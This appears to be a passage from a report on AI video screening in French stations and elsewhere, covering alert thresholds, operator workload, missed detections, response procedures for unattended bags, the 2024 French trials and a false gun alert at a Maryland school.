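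A manager choosing between A and B does not need most of this analysis. Setting A finds two more events and raises 120 more false alerts, so it is the better choice if missing one event is worse than raising 60 false alerts. At 90 seconds each, 60 false alerts take up an hour and a half of an operator's time. The harm from a missed event has to be averaged over all abandoned bags. Almost all of them are forgotten luggage, but a very rare one is dangerous, and few people would accept missing a bomb to save an hour and a half. Finding a harmless bag can also be expensive if the station then closes a platform.

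There is no agreed answer. The Home Office formula for live alerts favours B by a wide margin, 0.23 to 0.07, because it weights precision heavily. ActEV, a public evaluation of software that detects activities in video, scores each system over a range of thresholds. It plots the share of activities the system missed against the share of time in which it reported an activity that was not there, and ranks systems by the area under this curve up to the point where false alarms take up 20 percent of the time. This is reasonable for comparing research systems, but in a control room with 300 cameras, 20 percent would mean false alarms on an average of 60 cameras at any moment.

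### Why short-staffed rooms raise the threshold

The calculation above counts each false alert as a loss of 90 seconds, which is accurate only while the operators have time to spare. Once they are fully occupied, opening a false alert leaves another alert unopened, and that alert may be real.

The next table continues the invented example, on the assumption that operators open alerts in no particular order and that an alert nobody opens has no value.

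| Operator time for alerts per day | Real events found at setting A | Real events found at setting B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| 1 hour | 2.3 | 7 |
| 2 hours | 4.5 | 7 |
| 3 hours | 6.8 | 7 |
| 4 hours | 9 | 7 |

Setting A takes slightly more than three hours of operator time to find as many events as B. A manager with only one hour available is therefore right to raise the threshold, but this staffing limit means missing two events a day that the same software and cameras would have found with four hours of operator time.

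Each check may take longer than 90 seconds. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for a computer security analyst, or five minutes each. Checking a bag is a different job, but if it also took five minutes, the alerts would require more than 13 hours of work a day at setting A and about three at setting B.

Some engineers start from the workload and calculate the threshold from it. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a method for doing this with nearly 2,500 detectors running at once. The user sets the highest acceptable average alert rate, and the method calculates the threshold. With a limit of one alert a minute, a fixed threshold produced 0.64 alerts a minute. This guarantees a manageable workload, but the limit doesn't show how many real events fall below the threshold.

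In the French trials, operators at the Cannes film festival dealt with only about 26,000 of 37,000 alerts, and the city later raised the threshold to lighten their work. The Comité d’évaluation found that several sites had deliberately set the software to produce few alerts. For crowding, they often chose a high limit, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, which explains why there were no crowding alerts at the festival. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that the software reported none during the Olympics. If a site with such settings reports good precision, that is partly because of its threshold.

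The Paris police went further and left the detection of people who had fallen to the ground out of the operational phase, because in the first tests the software confused a person with any object of similar size. This has the same effect as setting the threshold so high that the detection rate is zero. It was probably the right choice for software that inaccurate, but it meant that the system did not cover all eight events in the decree, as people might have assumed it did.

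Staff shortages had several causes. The French software ran on a separate workstation, and the police struggled to spare someone to staff it during major events, when they were busiest. In towns, the law allowed only municipal police officers to use it, not the civilian staff who often watch the cameras, and towns may prefer to have their officers on the street. SNCF added no staff because early tests had produced few enough alerts for the operators already on duty to handle. It also left the software off in stations where no one could have reached the scene in time.

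### Bursts of alerts

Setting A's four hours of work a day would be easy for one operator if the alerts arrived evenly. They would come at 6.6 an hour, and the operator can check 40 an hour. Even if they arrived at random times, the wait would be short. For one operator and a fixed checking time, queueing theory gives

average wait = checking time × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the share of the operator's time that alerts take up. At setting A, u is 0.17 and the average wait is 9 seconds. The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast. It is 45 seconds when alerts fill half the operator's time, almost 7 minutes at 90 percent, and more than 14 minutes at 95 percent.

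This formula assumes that one alert does not make another more likely, which is often false. Rain can trigger alerts on many cameras at once by leaving puddles, a crowd can make several bags look unattended by hiding their owners, and new furniture can cause alerts wherever staff have put it. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) discusses this problem for systems that flag people when enough unlikely traits coincide. Its calculations treat people as independent, and it notes that shared causes such as mass gatherings would raise the number of false alerts above the calculated level.

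Suppose a cloudburst sets off 20 false alerts within a minute, and the next alert is for a real abandoned suitcase. A single operator who takes alerts in order will open it half an hour later. With two operators, the wait is 15 minutes. The burst barely changes the daily total, so a report that gives only the number of alerts per day will not show the delay.

Longer overloads leave a backlog. If 60 alerts arrive during a busy hour and the operator can check 40, 20 are still waiting when the hour ends. Even if alerts then drop back to 6.6 an hour, the operator needs another 36 minutes to catch up. The bursts also tend to come when the station is crowded, which is when a dangerous object could hurt the most people.

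Sorting the alert queue lets operators look at a person on the tracks before a bag, since the software labels the two differently. But sorting cannot put a real suitcase ahead of a puddle that the software has mistaken for one, unless the puddle has a lower score.

Technicians can also limit repeat alerts by setting a minimum time between two alerts from the same camera for the same kind of event. Without this limit, one maintenance worker on the tracks can set off a whole series. The Comité d’évaluation notes that the software may miss events if the minimum time is too long. RATP reduced it to 30 seconds because its stations were so busy. The operators would also have liked a button to pause a camera, for example during cleaning, but the software in the trials did not have one. A pause would also prevent alerts about anything else that happened on that camera.

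### Why operators rarely correct missed events

Operators can record the false alerts they dismiss, and after a few weeks technicians have a long list for adjusting the software. Missed events are not on that list because operators never see them. Human review therefore corrects false alerts much better than missed events. This is the main loss of oversight in first-pass screening, and checking alerts more carefully does not make up for it.

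Unnoticed missed events also distort decisions about the threshold. If the invented control room changes from A to B, precision more than triples and everybody notices that false alerts have fallen by 80 percent. Nobody notices the two additional missed events a day unless somebody finds the bags by other means, so the change looks like a pure improvement. However, fewer false alerts may also help operators, who can stop taking alerts seriously when too many are false.

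Silence is also misleading because events are so rare that a lack of alerts is almost no evidence that the software works. Axelsson calculated the probability that nothing is wrong when no alarm has sounded, and found that it stays close to 1 whatever the detection rate. At setting B, a minute of video without an alert has a 99.999 percent chance of containing no event. If the software were unplugged, the figure would be 99.998 percent.

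The French trials largely failed to measure how often the software missed events. The Comité explains that finding missed events requires people to watch all the video and compare what they find with the alerts, which the sites rarely had the resources to do. The Comité asked several times for checks on samples, but only some of the sites did any, and only occasionally.

At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, the software flagged two police patrols that had entered a detection zone. Nobody had checked whether other patrols had entered without triggering an alert, though the Comité thought this would have been easy. When the Comité asked, the police checked and found that no others had entered that day. The software had therefore missed no patrols, but this result rests on two events at one site. The Comité accepted lack of time as a reason for not testing crowd movements, but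 found it less convincing for simpler events.

The trials therefore produced precision figures for abandoned objects but no reliable detection rate. The French Senate considered the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it.

### Measuring what the software misses

The easiest way to estimate the software's detection rate is to compare its alerts with incident logs. Staff list the events that happened in view of a screened camera and that people discovered without the software's help, then count how many also produced an alert. If the log has 40 such events and the software flagged 28, the estimated detection rate is 70 percent. Including events that people know about only because of an alert would inflate the estimate, since the software detected all of them.

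SNCF tried comparing the software's alerts with logged events, but found no relevant event logged for the cameras and times being checked. It also looked into crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, but none of the cameras set up to detect crowding had a view of it. The comparison therefore produced no detection rate, but it revealed a gap in camera coverage. For a permanent system, SNCF's records of cordons around unattended objects could provide a larger list of events to check against. However, any log contains only what somebody noticed. A large suitcase in the middle of the concourse is more likely to be logged than a small rucksack behind a pillar, and it is probably easier for the software to detect too, so a detection rate estimated from a log will tend to be too high.

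Random samples of unflagged video can reveal events that both people and software missed, but reviewing them takes a lot of work. In the invented control room at setting B, suppose each of the three missed bags stays in view for 10 minutes. The bags then appear in 30 of the day's 432,000 minutes of video, so a reviewer would have to look at 14,400 random still pictures to expect to find one, which would take eight hours at two seconds a picture. If the reviewer looked at only 3,000 pictures and found nothing, up to about 0.1 percent of the video could still contain a missed bag, which is enough for 43 bags a day.

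It is more efficient to look where misses are likely. For one day, the operators could keep using B while the software also records the extra alerts that A would have raised. A second reviewer could check these 122 alerts in about three hours and would find two of the three missed events. The third scores too low even for A, so only a random sample or another source could uncover it. Reviewers also overlook things, so they should know exactly what to look for. In Näsholm and colleagues' experiment, the 20 people who knew this all found the parcel.

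When testers stage events, they don't have to search the footage for missed ones, because they know when and where each event happened. The Comité d'évaluation would have liked staff to leave objects, simulate fires and enter forbidden areas under real conditions to see whether the software reacted. A few tests are enough to expose a very poor system. If the software misses 30 percent of bags, there is less than a 3 percent chance that it will detect all ten bags in a test.

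Showing that a system is good takes more tests. Suppose staff leave 60 bags and the software detects every one. The true miss rate could still be above zero, and the question is how high it could be before 60 successes in a row became implausible. If the software missed 5 percent of bags, the probability of detecting all 60 would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 4.6 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, the result therefore rules out miss rates above about 5 percent and is compatible with anything below. A handy approximation for n tests without a miss is

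highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

To lower the upper limit on the miss rate to 1 percent, staff would need to test the software on about 300 bags without a miss. If the software missed three of the 60 bags, the best estimate of its miss rate would be 5 percent, but the true rate could be as high as about 12 percent.

These limits apply only to conditions like those in the test. A test with 60 bags in an empty corridor at noon doesn't show the miss rate in a crowded concourse in the evening. If staff test ten bags in each of six sets of conditions and the software finds all 60, the miss rate in any one set could still be as high as 26 percent. The bags should also vary in size and colour, and some should stand close to strangers, since the French software tended to miss those. If technicians later raise the threshold, staff have to repeat the tests, because the old results don't show how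 high the miss rate could be at the new setting.

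## How an operator checks an alert and chooses a response

An operator who opens an alert about an unattended bag has to find out whether there really is an unattended bag, and whether anybody needs to do more than take it to lost property. The operator can often answer the first question from the video, but somebody may have to go to the bag to answer the second.

### From the alert to a decision

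Suppose an alert for an abandoned bag comes in from a platform camera at 14:05 and the operator gets to the alert at 14:08. The operator first opens the live picture. If the bag is gone, the recording will show whether the owner came back for it or somebody else took it.

Next, the operator must find what caused the alert. A suitcase on an empty floor is quick to spot, but a busy concourse may have a dozen bags in view. The software may also have reacted to a bench, a puddle or a person sitting still. If nothing looks wrong, either the alert was false or the operator has overlooked the bag, and the operator cannot tell which from the picture alone.

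A nearby camera may show an owner standing behind a pillar or just outside the first picture. According to the Comité d’évaluation, SNCF's operators could check an alert using any of 11,000 fixed cameras in stations around Paris, although the software screened only about 300 of them at a time.

The operator then rewinds the recording. If the time limit is one minute, the owner walked away at about 14:04, so the footage from just before that should show who put the bag down and how. Somebody who drops a rucksack while running for a train looks different from somebody who pushes it behind a bin and glances around, though neither recording proves intent. The operator can then try to follow the owner from camera to camera. The French rules barred the software from searching for owners but allowed operators to do so by hand, as with any CCTV.

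Speed matters because the owner may leave the station. At an ordinary walking pace of about 80 metres a minute, the owner is probably still there at 14:08 but may be on a train by 14:20. SNCF has to complete an inquiry into the object's surroundings within 20 minutes of its discovery. It told the Comité that earlier alerts could make owners easier to find, which would avoid some cordons.

The operator then dismisses the alert, keeps watching, or escalates it to someone who can act. Keeping watch makes sense when a suitcase's owner is reading the departures board, but it needs a time limit. Otherwise the operator moves on to the next alert, which has the same effect as dismissing the first. Omnilert's *The Promise and Limits of AI in Security*, a sales article from an American maker of gun-detection software, adds the option of asking staff on site, who may know that the person on camera is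 a maintenance worker carrying a tool. If the alert is about a bag, calling someone on the platform may also be quicker than spending ten minutes rewinding the video.

### The HOT protocol

For judging the bag itself, British police and security authorities recommend a short test called HOT, for hidden, obviously suspicious and typical. ProtectUK sets it out as follows:

- **Hidden:** has somebody deliberately hidden the item or tried to conceal it?
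- **Obviously suspicious:** are there visible wires, circuit boards, batteries, tape, liquids or putty-like substances? Did somebody behave suspiciously before staff found it? Does it seem to pose an immediate threat to life?
- **Typical:** is it the kind of thing people would expect to find in this place?

A yes to either of the first two questions is a bad sign, while a yes to the third is reassuring. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) pocket card *Security is everyone's responsibility* words the third as "not typical", so that a yes to any of the three is a bad sign.

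HOT came out of the railways, where it has to work despite a great deal of lost property. British rail staff deal with more than 250,000 unattended items in a typical year, according to the trade magazine Professional Security. The magazine also describes how, in August 1994, a British Transport Police officer found a bag concealed in a litter bin outside Oxford Circus underground station. The officer noticed that the bag weighed at least two kilograms more than expected and contained electrical components. The response protected the public and recovered forensic evidence.

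That bag would have been hard for first-pass screening to catch. A camera cannot measure weight, and software that looks for objects standing alone on the floor is unlikely to detect one inside a bin. Hidden items are the most suspicious under the first HOT question, but the software is least likely to flag them. When the software does flag a bag, an operator at a screen can apply only part of the test. The recording may show somebody hiding it, and an operator who knows the station can judge whether it is typical, but wires and tape are often too small to see from a camera near the ceiling. ProtectUK's guidance addresses this by having staff at the scene look at the item, ask people nearby about it, and check CCTV for suspicious behaviour beforehand.

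If the item still looks dangerous, staff move on to the "four Cs". They confirm the suspicion, then clear the area without touching the item, communicate with the police and their control room, and control access until it is safe. They should not use a radio or telephone within 15 metres of the item. According to the NPSA card, the police will want to know what the item is, where it is, when somebody found it, why it is suspicious and who the witnesses are. An operator with the recording can often tell them the time it was found, to the second.

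French practice has relied more on cordons and specialists, but it may be moving closer to the British approach. Sortiraparis' *Lost luggage on the train* describes a letter in which the Paris police prefect told RATP to distinguish forgotten luggage from suspicious objects. Under the new guidelines, luggage counts as dangerous only if its shape, composition or markings indicate a serious risk of explosives, as a gas canister or electric wires might. *Les bagages abandonnés* (2025), a position paper from the French federation of transport users (Fnaut), recommends a faster check modelled on English practice.

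### The ladder of responses

SNCF's *Bagage abandonné en gare* describes the railway's staged response to an abandoned bag. If nobody claims the bag, staff set up a first cordon and wait for a dog team or the police, and bomb-disposal experts may widen the cordon later. Several French bodies have published figures for parts of this response. The rail regulator, the Autorité de régulation des transports, approved prices for SNCF's security services in its *Avis n° 2025-090 du 9 décembre 2025*. Meizonnet, a member of parliament, complained about the wait for bomb disposal in a 2023 written question to the transport minister, *Question sur les bagages abandonnés dans les transports en commun*.

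| Response | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Staff ask the owner to come back | A few minutes, if the owner hears it |
| Sending security staff | Somebody examines the item and asks people nearby | €99.25 an hour for an SNCF security officer (Autorité de régulation des transports) |
| First cordon | Staff keep passengers away from the item | Part of the station closes, and trains may stop |
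| Explosives dog team | A handler and dog check the item for explosives | €1,167 for a standard day of 7 hours 45 minutes (Autorité de régulation des transports) |
| Bomb disposal | Experts examine the item and may widen the cordon | A wait of two to three hours in towns such as Angers (Meizonnet) |
| Evacuation | Everybody leaves the station or a large part of it | Traffic stops, and passengers wait outside |

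Security officers' time costs little compared with the disruption from an abandoned bag. Two SNCF officers cost about €99 for half an hour, whereas RATP's *Lost or found luggage* puts the average interruption to traffic at one hour per abandoned bag. SNCF gives a shorter average of 19 minutes to deal with a bag, perhaps because this includes bags whose owners soon return. Even a short stop has long effects at busy times. A suburban RER line takes two to three hours to recover from a suspicious package at rush hour, according to *New Dog Detection Teams* by Île-de-France Mobilités, the Paris region's transport authority. SNCF counted 35,500 trains delayed or cancelled because of unattended items in 2022.

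Sending a dog team first avoids many calls to bomb disposal. The transport ministry told Meizonnet that an order of March 2022 gives a dog team 20 minutes to assess an item before anyone has to call the bomb-disposal service. Fnaut reports that SNCF's dog teams in Bordeaux dealt with 76 percent of abandoned-object cases between January and October 2025, and only 5 percent then led to a call to bomb disposal. Île-de-France Mobilités expected the teams to save passengers 45 to 55 minutes.

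The dogs have to be close by for this to work. At Châtelet–Les Halles, the large interchange in central Paris, they arrive within three minutes, according to RATP's *Abandoned luggage*. Station companies that subscribe to SNCF's service pay for days of duty, however many call-outs they make. Other companies pay €1,167 for a single intervention by a team already in the station. An operator at a subscribing station therefore has little financial reason to hesitate before calling the dogs, although the cordon still disrupts passengers.

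An ordinary object can lead to an evacuation. The Connexion's *Travel disruption* describes how the authorities cleared Avignon station over a bag about the size of hand luggage, left against a wall near the entrance, although nothing indicated that it contained anything dangerous. In Britain, ProtectUK's minimum evacuation distance is 100 metres for a rucksack, 200 metres for a car or wheelie bin, and 400 metres for a van or lorry. A circle with a 100-metre radius covers about 31,000 square metres, or more than four football pitches, which in many stations would include the whole concourse.

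Leaving the building is not always the safest choice. British government guidance on bomb threats, *Recognising the terrorist threat* (2017), warns that an evacuation route may lead people past a device outside. In that case it may be better to move them further inside, away from windows and outer walls.

Staff need not escalate one step at a time. A gas cylinder with wires attached justifies clearing the area immediately. For an ordinary suitcase, the sensible first step is the least disruptive check that could settle the matter, which is often looking for the owner on video. RATP told the Comité that an immediate check by camera can make a cordon or a dog team unnecessary. This is a large part of the case for detecting abandoned objects early, because RATP suspends trains as a precaution when someone leaves an object on its network.

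### Who checked and who decided at RATP and SNCF

The French state bought the software for the trials and supplied it to both RATP and SNCF, but the two organised the checking of alerts differently.

RATP put the operators who handled alerts in a separate room because fitting more screens into its security command post would have been difficult. The operators opened every alert. If a real event seemed possible, they told the command post what type of event it was and which camera showed it. Only the command post decided whether to intervene. In doubtful cases, two people checked the alert together and consulted the command post. Staff then filled in an alarm form. Depending on their assessment, a station employee or a nearby security team might go to look.

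This kept most false alerts from reaching the command post (during the Olympics, the room forwarded 14 of 1,569 alerts). But the room and the command post both had to accept a real event before anybody responded. If each wrongly rejected one real event in 20, and their mistakes were independent, only about 90 percent of the real events that the software flagged would lead to a response. The command post could not correct the room's wrong dismissals because it never received those alerts. Checking in pairs reduces this risk only when the first person has doubts.

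At SNCF, alerts went straight to the video operators in the system they used every day. Each alert contained only the camera, the date and time, and the type of event. The software outlined people and objects for its own analysis but deleted that video immediately. SNCF did not give operators access to the supplier's program, which limited the cybersecurity risk. Operators therefore had to find the cause of the alert in the ordinary video, then decide whether to call a team.

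Two alerts about people in forbidden areas show how this could work. After the first, an operator saw on live video that somebody had entered a closed tunnel and called railway security officers. The official report of the offence named the operator as the witness and did not mention the software. After the second, an operator confirmed that a person was on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord and alerted the station's security staff. The national police caught the person further along. People on tracks are easier to confirm than bags because it is usually clear whether they belong there.

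### Whether to mark the cause on the picture

Neither supplier's software showed operators what had triggered an alert, although technicians could see it while setting up the cameras. RATP would have liked a mark on the picture, such as a box around the suspected bag. SNCF did not want one because it preferred its operators to analyse the picture without the software influencing them. The municipal police in Cannes also stressed that officers should search actively, so that human control would be effective.

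SNCF's operators told the Comité that, without a mark, they had to search the picture and other video for the reason behind an alert, and that this was not always easy. One of them, though, said after an early test that he always understood why false alerts had happened. The Comité thought a mark could make checking simpler and help explain errors.

When the software has mistaken a bench for a bag, a box around the bench lets the operator dismiss the alert in a second or two. Without the box, the operator may search for a minute and still be unsure. Worse, they may miss a small rucksack and dismiss a correct alert as false. But a box labelled "abandoned object" also suggests that the alert is correct, and may draw attention away from the owner standing a few metres away.

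The trials did not compare the two approaches, so the disagreement is a matter of judgement. The experiment by Näsholm and colleagues partly supports RATP's position, since all 20 people who knew what to look for found the parcel. But SNCF's operators also knew what kind of event to look for, and the experiment did not test whether a box would have helped further.

A control room could settle this by staging events, showing the mark on a random half of alerts, and comparing how long operators took, how many real bags they dismissed and how many false alerts they escalated. It could also try a compromise in which the operator looks at the plain picture first, then presses a button to see the mark. This would keep the first look independent but add a few seconds.

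### What the operator needs in order to decide

An operator who clicks "dismiss" or "confirm" makes a real decision only if they have enough information to tell whether the software is wrong. If the alert is for an abandoned object, a single picture may be enough to see that the object is a bench, but the operator needs the recording and other cameras to see that the owner has gone to buy coffee. The operator also has to notice the alert. In Paris, police operators asked for a sound with each alert because without one they had to keep watching the alert screen. They also had to work with three different interfaces.

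The time needed to check an alert depends on the event. Omnilert claims that a reviewer can typically check a possible gun in under 10 seconds, using a short clip. The company has an interest in making human review look quick, and its article also repeats the untraceable claim that people miss 95 percent of activity after 22 minutes. Still, a few seconds may be enough to see that an object is a phone, though not to rewind a recording, find a bag's owner and follow that person through a station.

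Operators need to know the software and the place, and how to judge a scene. RATP gave each of its people about an hour of training on the software, plus training on data protection. The Paris police used a two-hour module on settings and record-keeping, while SNCF had three two-hour modules, including one on ethics that it had added itself. These operators already knew how to use CCTV, so short courses may have been enough to teach them the program, but maintaining their skill at checking takes longer. Cannes wanted to avoid automating everything and to make its officers check frequently, partly so that they would not lose the ability to do the job themselves.

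The operator must also have the authority to dismiss an alert. If staff can escalate on their own but need a manager's permission to dismiss, escalating is easier whenever the manager is busy. It is also easier if they expect to be blamed for a wrong dismissal but not for an unnecessary cordon. The human check then adds a delay without filtering out many false alerts.

An operator's decision to respond is of little use unless someone can reach the scene. At Vaires-sur-Marne, police patrols, some of them on bicycles, could reach the island under surveillance fairly quickly, and drones helped check alerts before the patrols arrived. According to the Comité, RATP halved the time between an alert and its staff's intervention.

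Finally, somebody has to record what happened, which the law in France also required. The supplier's software could not produce the log automatically, so police operators kept a spreadsheet by hand alongside their other work. Officers in Cannes also kept a manual register at first, and later got an electronic log with a window for handling alerts. A useful record includes the operator's reason for dismissing an alert, because without it nobody can later tell whether the operator checked the alert carefully or dismissed it by reflex. The record should also include who learned of the decision, which mattered a great deal at a school in Maryland.

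### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Trained staff checked the alert and cancelled it within two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed a student.

Baltimore County Public Schools introduced the software in 2023 and had it in every school by spring 2024, using more than 7,000 cameras. The school system's *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and Councilman Julian Jones, explains the procedure. Safety staff in the central office review each alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody should take further action. Principals and other staff are also notified of alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

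The statement gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sent an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a schools facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
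| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reported that officers arrived with guns drawn. Stevens wrote in the newspaper AFRO that they handcuffed the student at gunpoint. They searched him and found no weapon. The student later told The Baltimore Banner that police had shown him the picture and that it looked like a bag of chips. An Omnilert spokesperson told the Banner that the image closely resembled a gun.

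The reviewers had judged the picture correctly, whichever description is fairer. A school system spokesperson cited by KVIA said that the principal, Kate Smith, had not immediately realised that they had cancelled the alert. Smith contacted the resource officer, who passed the report on, and the precinct sent officers. The spokesperson at first said that Smith had followed protocol by contacting the resource officer, but the school system later explained that it expects administrators to deal directly with the central security office. There was a human in the loop throughout, since the software did not call the police, but the people who did were acting on an alert that the reviewers had already cancelled.

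One of the three reviewers worked with the same police department that sent officers 17 minutes later. The correct decision was therefore known within the department, but it evidently did not reach the officers on their way to the school. The same could happen in a station if an operator dismisses an alert about a suitcase after a guard has heard about it by radio and begun to clear the platform. Whoever dismisses an alert has to tell everybody who received it, and anyone about to act on an old alert should first check whether it still stands.

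Afterwards, the school system promised to add reminders of what Omnilert notifications mean to its annual safety training. Administrators with concerns are to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools directly. The police said they would remind school resource officers of the after-hours procedures. The school system also offered counselling to the affected students and staff.

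These measures depend on people remembering the procedure during a frightening few minutes. The school system could instead withhold notifications from principals until the central office has validated an alert. At Kenwood, this would have prevented the principal from acting on the false alert, but if a gun were real, it would delay the warning by a minute or two, when staff might need to lock the doors. Alternatively, principals could keep getting the early warning, and the police could call the central office before sending armed officers to an unvalidated alert. The joint statement announced neither change, so a principal can still receive an alert and overlook the cancellation.

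## Field trials in France and London

French towns and transport companies had bought screening software before 2023, although its legality was uncertain. The law of May 2023 allowed a trial until 31 March 2025 and required an assessment of the results. The Comité d'évaluation carried out the assessment and reported in January 2025. Its members included members of parliament, academics, a judge, a lawyer and representatives of the organisations that used the software. Most of its figures come from those organisations, which counted the alerts and used their own criteria to judge whether each was correct.

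### How France ran its trials

Four organisations took part: the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the town of Cannes. They began operational use with a Black Eyed Peas concert in April 2024. By the end of December they had run the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The camera total adds together the most cameras each organisation used in a single test: about 190 for the police, 300 each for SNCF and RATP, and 17 for Cannes. RATP alone used 830 different cameras during the Olympics, because it switched to a new set of 250 to 300 every two or three days as the events moved around the city.

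The interior ministry chose the software for all users. A national testing laboratory ran five competing products on footage that the ministry had made for the test, and the ministry based 60 percent of the score on technical quality and 40 percent on price. Wintics won the contracts for the Paris region and for transport, and Videtics won the one that covered Cannes. A third company, ChapsVision, won the contract for regions where nobody took part. All the Paris users therefore tested Wintics's software, and only Cannes tested Videtics's. When Cannes had worse results than SNCF, the cause could have been the product, the cameras, the settings or the crowd.

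The ministry excluded software that keeps learning from the footage it analyses. The suppliers trained their models beforehand, and technicians could then adjust only the detection areas, time limits and other settings. The software therefore did not learn from operators' dismissals, even when the same object, such as a bench, repeatedly triggered alerts. The suppliers did use some of the reported errors to train better versions, but did not have time to install all of these improvements before the Olympics. The Comité attributes the progress that users saw during the year to better settings and more experienced staff.

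The state had committed about €886,000 by January 2025: €385,000 for RATP, €238,000 for SNCF, €222,000 for the Paris police and €41,000 for Cannes. These sums went to the suppliers, so they don't include the cost of the users' staff time. SNCF paid per camera, which is one reason it never screened more than 300 cameras at once.

### Unattended objects

SNCF and RATP are the only users with useful figures for unattended objects. The Paris police did not look for such objects because they expected little benefit on the street, and Cannes got no convincing alert for one during its film festival. The table gives the counts for the Olympics, with RATP's other events for comparison.

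| Alerts during the Olympics | All | False | Correct | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, unattended objects | 270 | 168 | 102 | 21 |
| RATP, unattended objects | 193 | 151 | 42 | 2 |
| RATP, people in forbidden areas | 1,546 | 324 | 1,222 | 11 |
| RATP, crowding | 346 | 41 | 305 | 1 |
| RATP, all events | 2,085 | 516 | 1,569 | 14 |

At SNCF, 38 percent of the alerts for unattended objects were correct. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for maintenance items such as cleaning equipment, so 21 alerts, or 8 percent of all alerts, were relevant. At RATP, 22 percent were correct and 1 percent were relevant.

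The two companies measured relevance differently, so the comparison does not show that SNCF's system was eight times as useful. SNCF went by the type of object and counted any luggage as potentially relevant. RATP apparently counted only the cases that its staff thought worth escalating, since its 14 relevant cases match the number that its screening room passed to the security command post. A forgotten suitcase whose owner soon came back could be relevant by SNCF's measure and irrelevant by RATP's. None of SNCF's 21 relevant alerts led to an intervention.

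SNCF's operators had to open about 13 alerts for each relevant object, and RATP's had to open 97. If each check took 90 seconds, as in the invented control room, finding one relevant object would take 19 minutes at SNCF and almost two and a half hours at RATP. Even the longer time could be acceptable if the checks prevented a stoppage on a busy line, but the Comité has no count of stoppages or cordons that the alerts prevented.

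Alerts were also infrequent despite the low precision. SNCF looked for unattended objects on 161 cameras, so it had about one false alert per camera during the entire Games. After an early test, an SNCF operator told the Comité that the number of false alerts was not a nuisance, although operators had more mixed opinions about unattended objects than about other events.

The staff in RATP's room had more to do. They had to check 2,085 alerts in 20 days, or just over 100 a day. Of these, 1,569 were correct and 516 were false. They forwarded 14 of the correct alerts.

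### People in forbidden areas

The software was much better at detecting people in forbidden areas than at detecting unattended objects, which requires it to identify an object, find its owner and time the owner's absence. At RATP, 79 percent of alerts for people in forbidden areas were correct. At SNCF, across six events covering 56 days, 660 of 893 intrusion alerts were correct (74 percent), compared with 206 of 629 alerts for unattended objects (33 percent).

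SNCF also reported that over 80 percent of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, but its other figures contradict this. There were 714 alerts for intrusions, 270 for objects and 5 for crowding. Since 102 of the object alerts and all 5 crowding alerts were correct, at least 685 intrusion alerts would also have had to be correct for the total to pass 80 percent. SNCF recorded only 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six events, so at most about 78 percent of the Olympic alerts could have been correct. The share was lower if any of the 660 came from the other five events.

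Even a correct intrusion alert may not be relevant. Some of SNCF's alerts were for people who had entered a closed area to urinate, and in Cannes all the intruders were the festival's own security guards. RATP forwarded about one in 140 intrusion alerts to its command post, and about one in 150 at SNCF led to an intervention. The software's higher precision for intrusions saved operators from many false alerts, but most of the alerts they checked still required no action.

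There were too few crowd movements to judge how well the software detects them. The Paris police list them among the events it detected satisfactorily, but they received only two such alerts during the Paralympics, both correct. There is better evidence on crowding, which produced 401 alerts in the same period, 42 of them false.

### What came of the alerts

SNCF made seven interventions because of the software, six for intrusions and one for an unattended object. The object was at the Gare du Nord during the Paralympics, and staff put up a cordon and sent for a dog team. The Paris police made one intervention, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. Together, SNCF and the police committed €460,000, or about €57,500 per intervention. A permanent system would probably cost less per intervention, because setting up the cameras took much of the time in these short trials.

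The number of interventions depends heavily on how they are defined. The Paris police reported that 55 of their alerts during the Paralympics had been useful and had led the control room to take action. The Comité counted an intervention only if nobody would have noticed the situation without the software, and by that definition the police had one in the whole trial. RATP's room forwarded 62 cases to the command post over the year. RATP describes all 62 as operational interventions, but the Comité writes that only some led staff to intervene.

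The Olympics were also a poor test of whether the software could catch events that people would miss, because police, soldiers, station staff and volunteers were everywhere and could see most problems themselves. At one stadium, the police had pointed a camera screened by the software at a side entrance that officers were already guarding. SNCF left the software off at the stations around the Stade de France for this reason, and used it at stations such as Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, where staff could not cover every area. The Comité saw a real benefit for the police mainly at Vaires-sur-Marne, where the cameras covered a large uninhabited island without permanent patrols.

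### The work the software created

The Paris police needed a full-time operator to handle the alerts and keep the log by hand, and they had to train people to use the software. Before the Games, commanders had more urgent preparations and were reluctant to release people for training. Fewer than ten operators had learned the software by the Olympics, and about twenty more learned it for the Paralympics. The operator at the Roland-Garros tennis tournament needed several attempts to find thresholds that made sense for the police. One officer told the Comité during the Olympics that the technology was perhaps the future, but not the present.

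The trial at the Cannes film festival went far worse. In 13 days, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts, or one every 30 seconds, day and night. One officer at a time was on duty to handle them. The officers handled 25,639 alerts and left the other 11,555 unhandled. Even without breaks, they would have had an average of only 44 seconds for each alert they handled, and none of those alerts required anyone to go to the scene.

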